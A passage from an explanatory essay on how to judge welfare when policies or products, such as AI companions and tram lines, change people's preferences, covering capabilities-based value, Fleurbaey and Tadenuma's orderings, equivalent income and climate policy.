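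Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, proposes replacing preference satisfaction as the measure of value. Because AI systems can satisfy wants that they helped to create, Ruan would judge them by how much they add to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, including health, agency and relationships. This standard could stay the same when tastes change. But the framework has no equations or theorems, and it leaves the choice of dimensions, thresholds and decision procedures to whoever applies it. As with any list of goods, applying it may also mean overruling people's judgments about their own lives.

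### Ranking outcomes together with preferences

Fleurbaey and Tadenuma (2014), in *Universal Social Orderings*, propose ranking pairs made of an allocation and a preference profile, instead of ranking outcomes alone. We could then compare "everyone sings and prefers singing" with "everyone watches the feed and prefers the feed". They designed these orderings to evaluate policies that change a population's size or its members' preferences, and to compare living standards across countries. Because a single ordering covers all the pairs, its rankings can't form a cycle or place each of two pairs above the other.

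The ordering does for society what an extended preference does for one person. Pairing X and Y with each of the two possible preference profiles gives four pairs. In the attached society, the Pareto criterion ranks X above Y when people prefer X, and Y above X when they prefer Y. Even without ties, there are six ways to combine these two rankings into a single ranking of all four pairs, so, as in the one-person case, we need some further principle to choose between them.

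One candidate is equivalent income at a chosen set of reference prices. In the market example, Ana had a budget of 12 at equal prices both before and after her taste changed, so with those prices as the reference, her equivalent income is 12 both times. If the reference prices are instead 0.5 for the feed and 1 for music, her equivalent income is about 10.1 with her earlier taste and 7.1 with her later one. If those two prices are swapped, it is about 7.1 with her earlier taste and 10.1 with her later one. The choice of reference prices therefore determines whether this measure counts the change in her taste as a gain, a loss or neither.

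Uncertainty about future preferences makes the problem harder. In *Universal social welfare orderings and risk*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2025) consider policies that might affect what people receive, whether they exist and what they prefer. They show that no social ordering can satisfy minimal requirements of fairness, rationality and respect for what people prefer before they know how things will turn out. We could drop the last requirement and judge outcomes by how people fare in the end. Companies that launch AI companions face this uncertainty, since they can't know exactly what their users will come to want. If we dropped the requirement, we might have to reject a launch that every user would have accepted beforehand.

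Climate policy raises the same questions. A city that builds tram lines may raise a generation that likes trams, which would make it cheaper to cut emissions and might change how high a carbon tax should be. VoxEU's *For climate economics, preferences can and should be treated as endogenous* argues that policies that influence how preferences form can increase welfare when governments combine them with carbon pricing. It cites an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimate that demand-side measures could cut emissions by 40–70%. It also notes that Mattauch and Hepburn, Fleurbaey and Tadenuma, and von Weizsäcker have developed precise ways to judge welfare when preferences change, but reach different conclusions.

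Part of the case for the trams doesn't depend on choosing between these methods. Lower emissions benefit people threatened by floods whether or not commuters come to like trams. The tram lines don't change how much those people mind being flooded, so we can judge the benefit by preferences the policy doesn't affect. Ana's companion also affects people whose tastes it doesn't change, such as the other singers, who have lost a member of their choir. Their loss counts against what the companion did, but it isn't evidence about whether Ana is better off.
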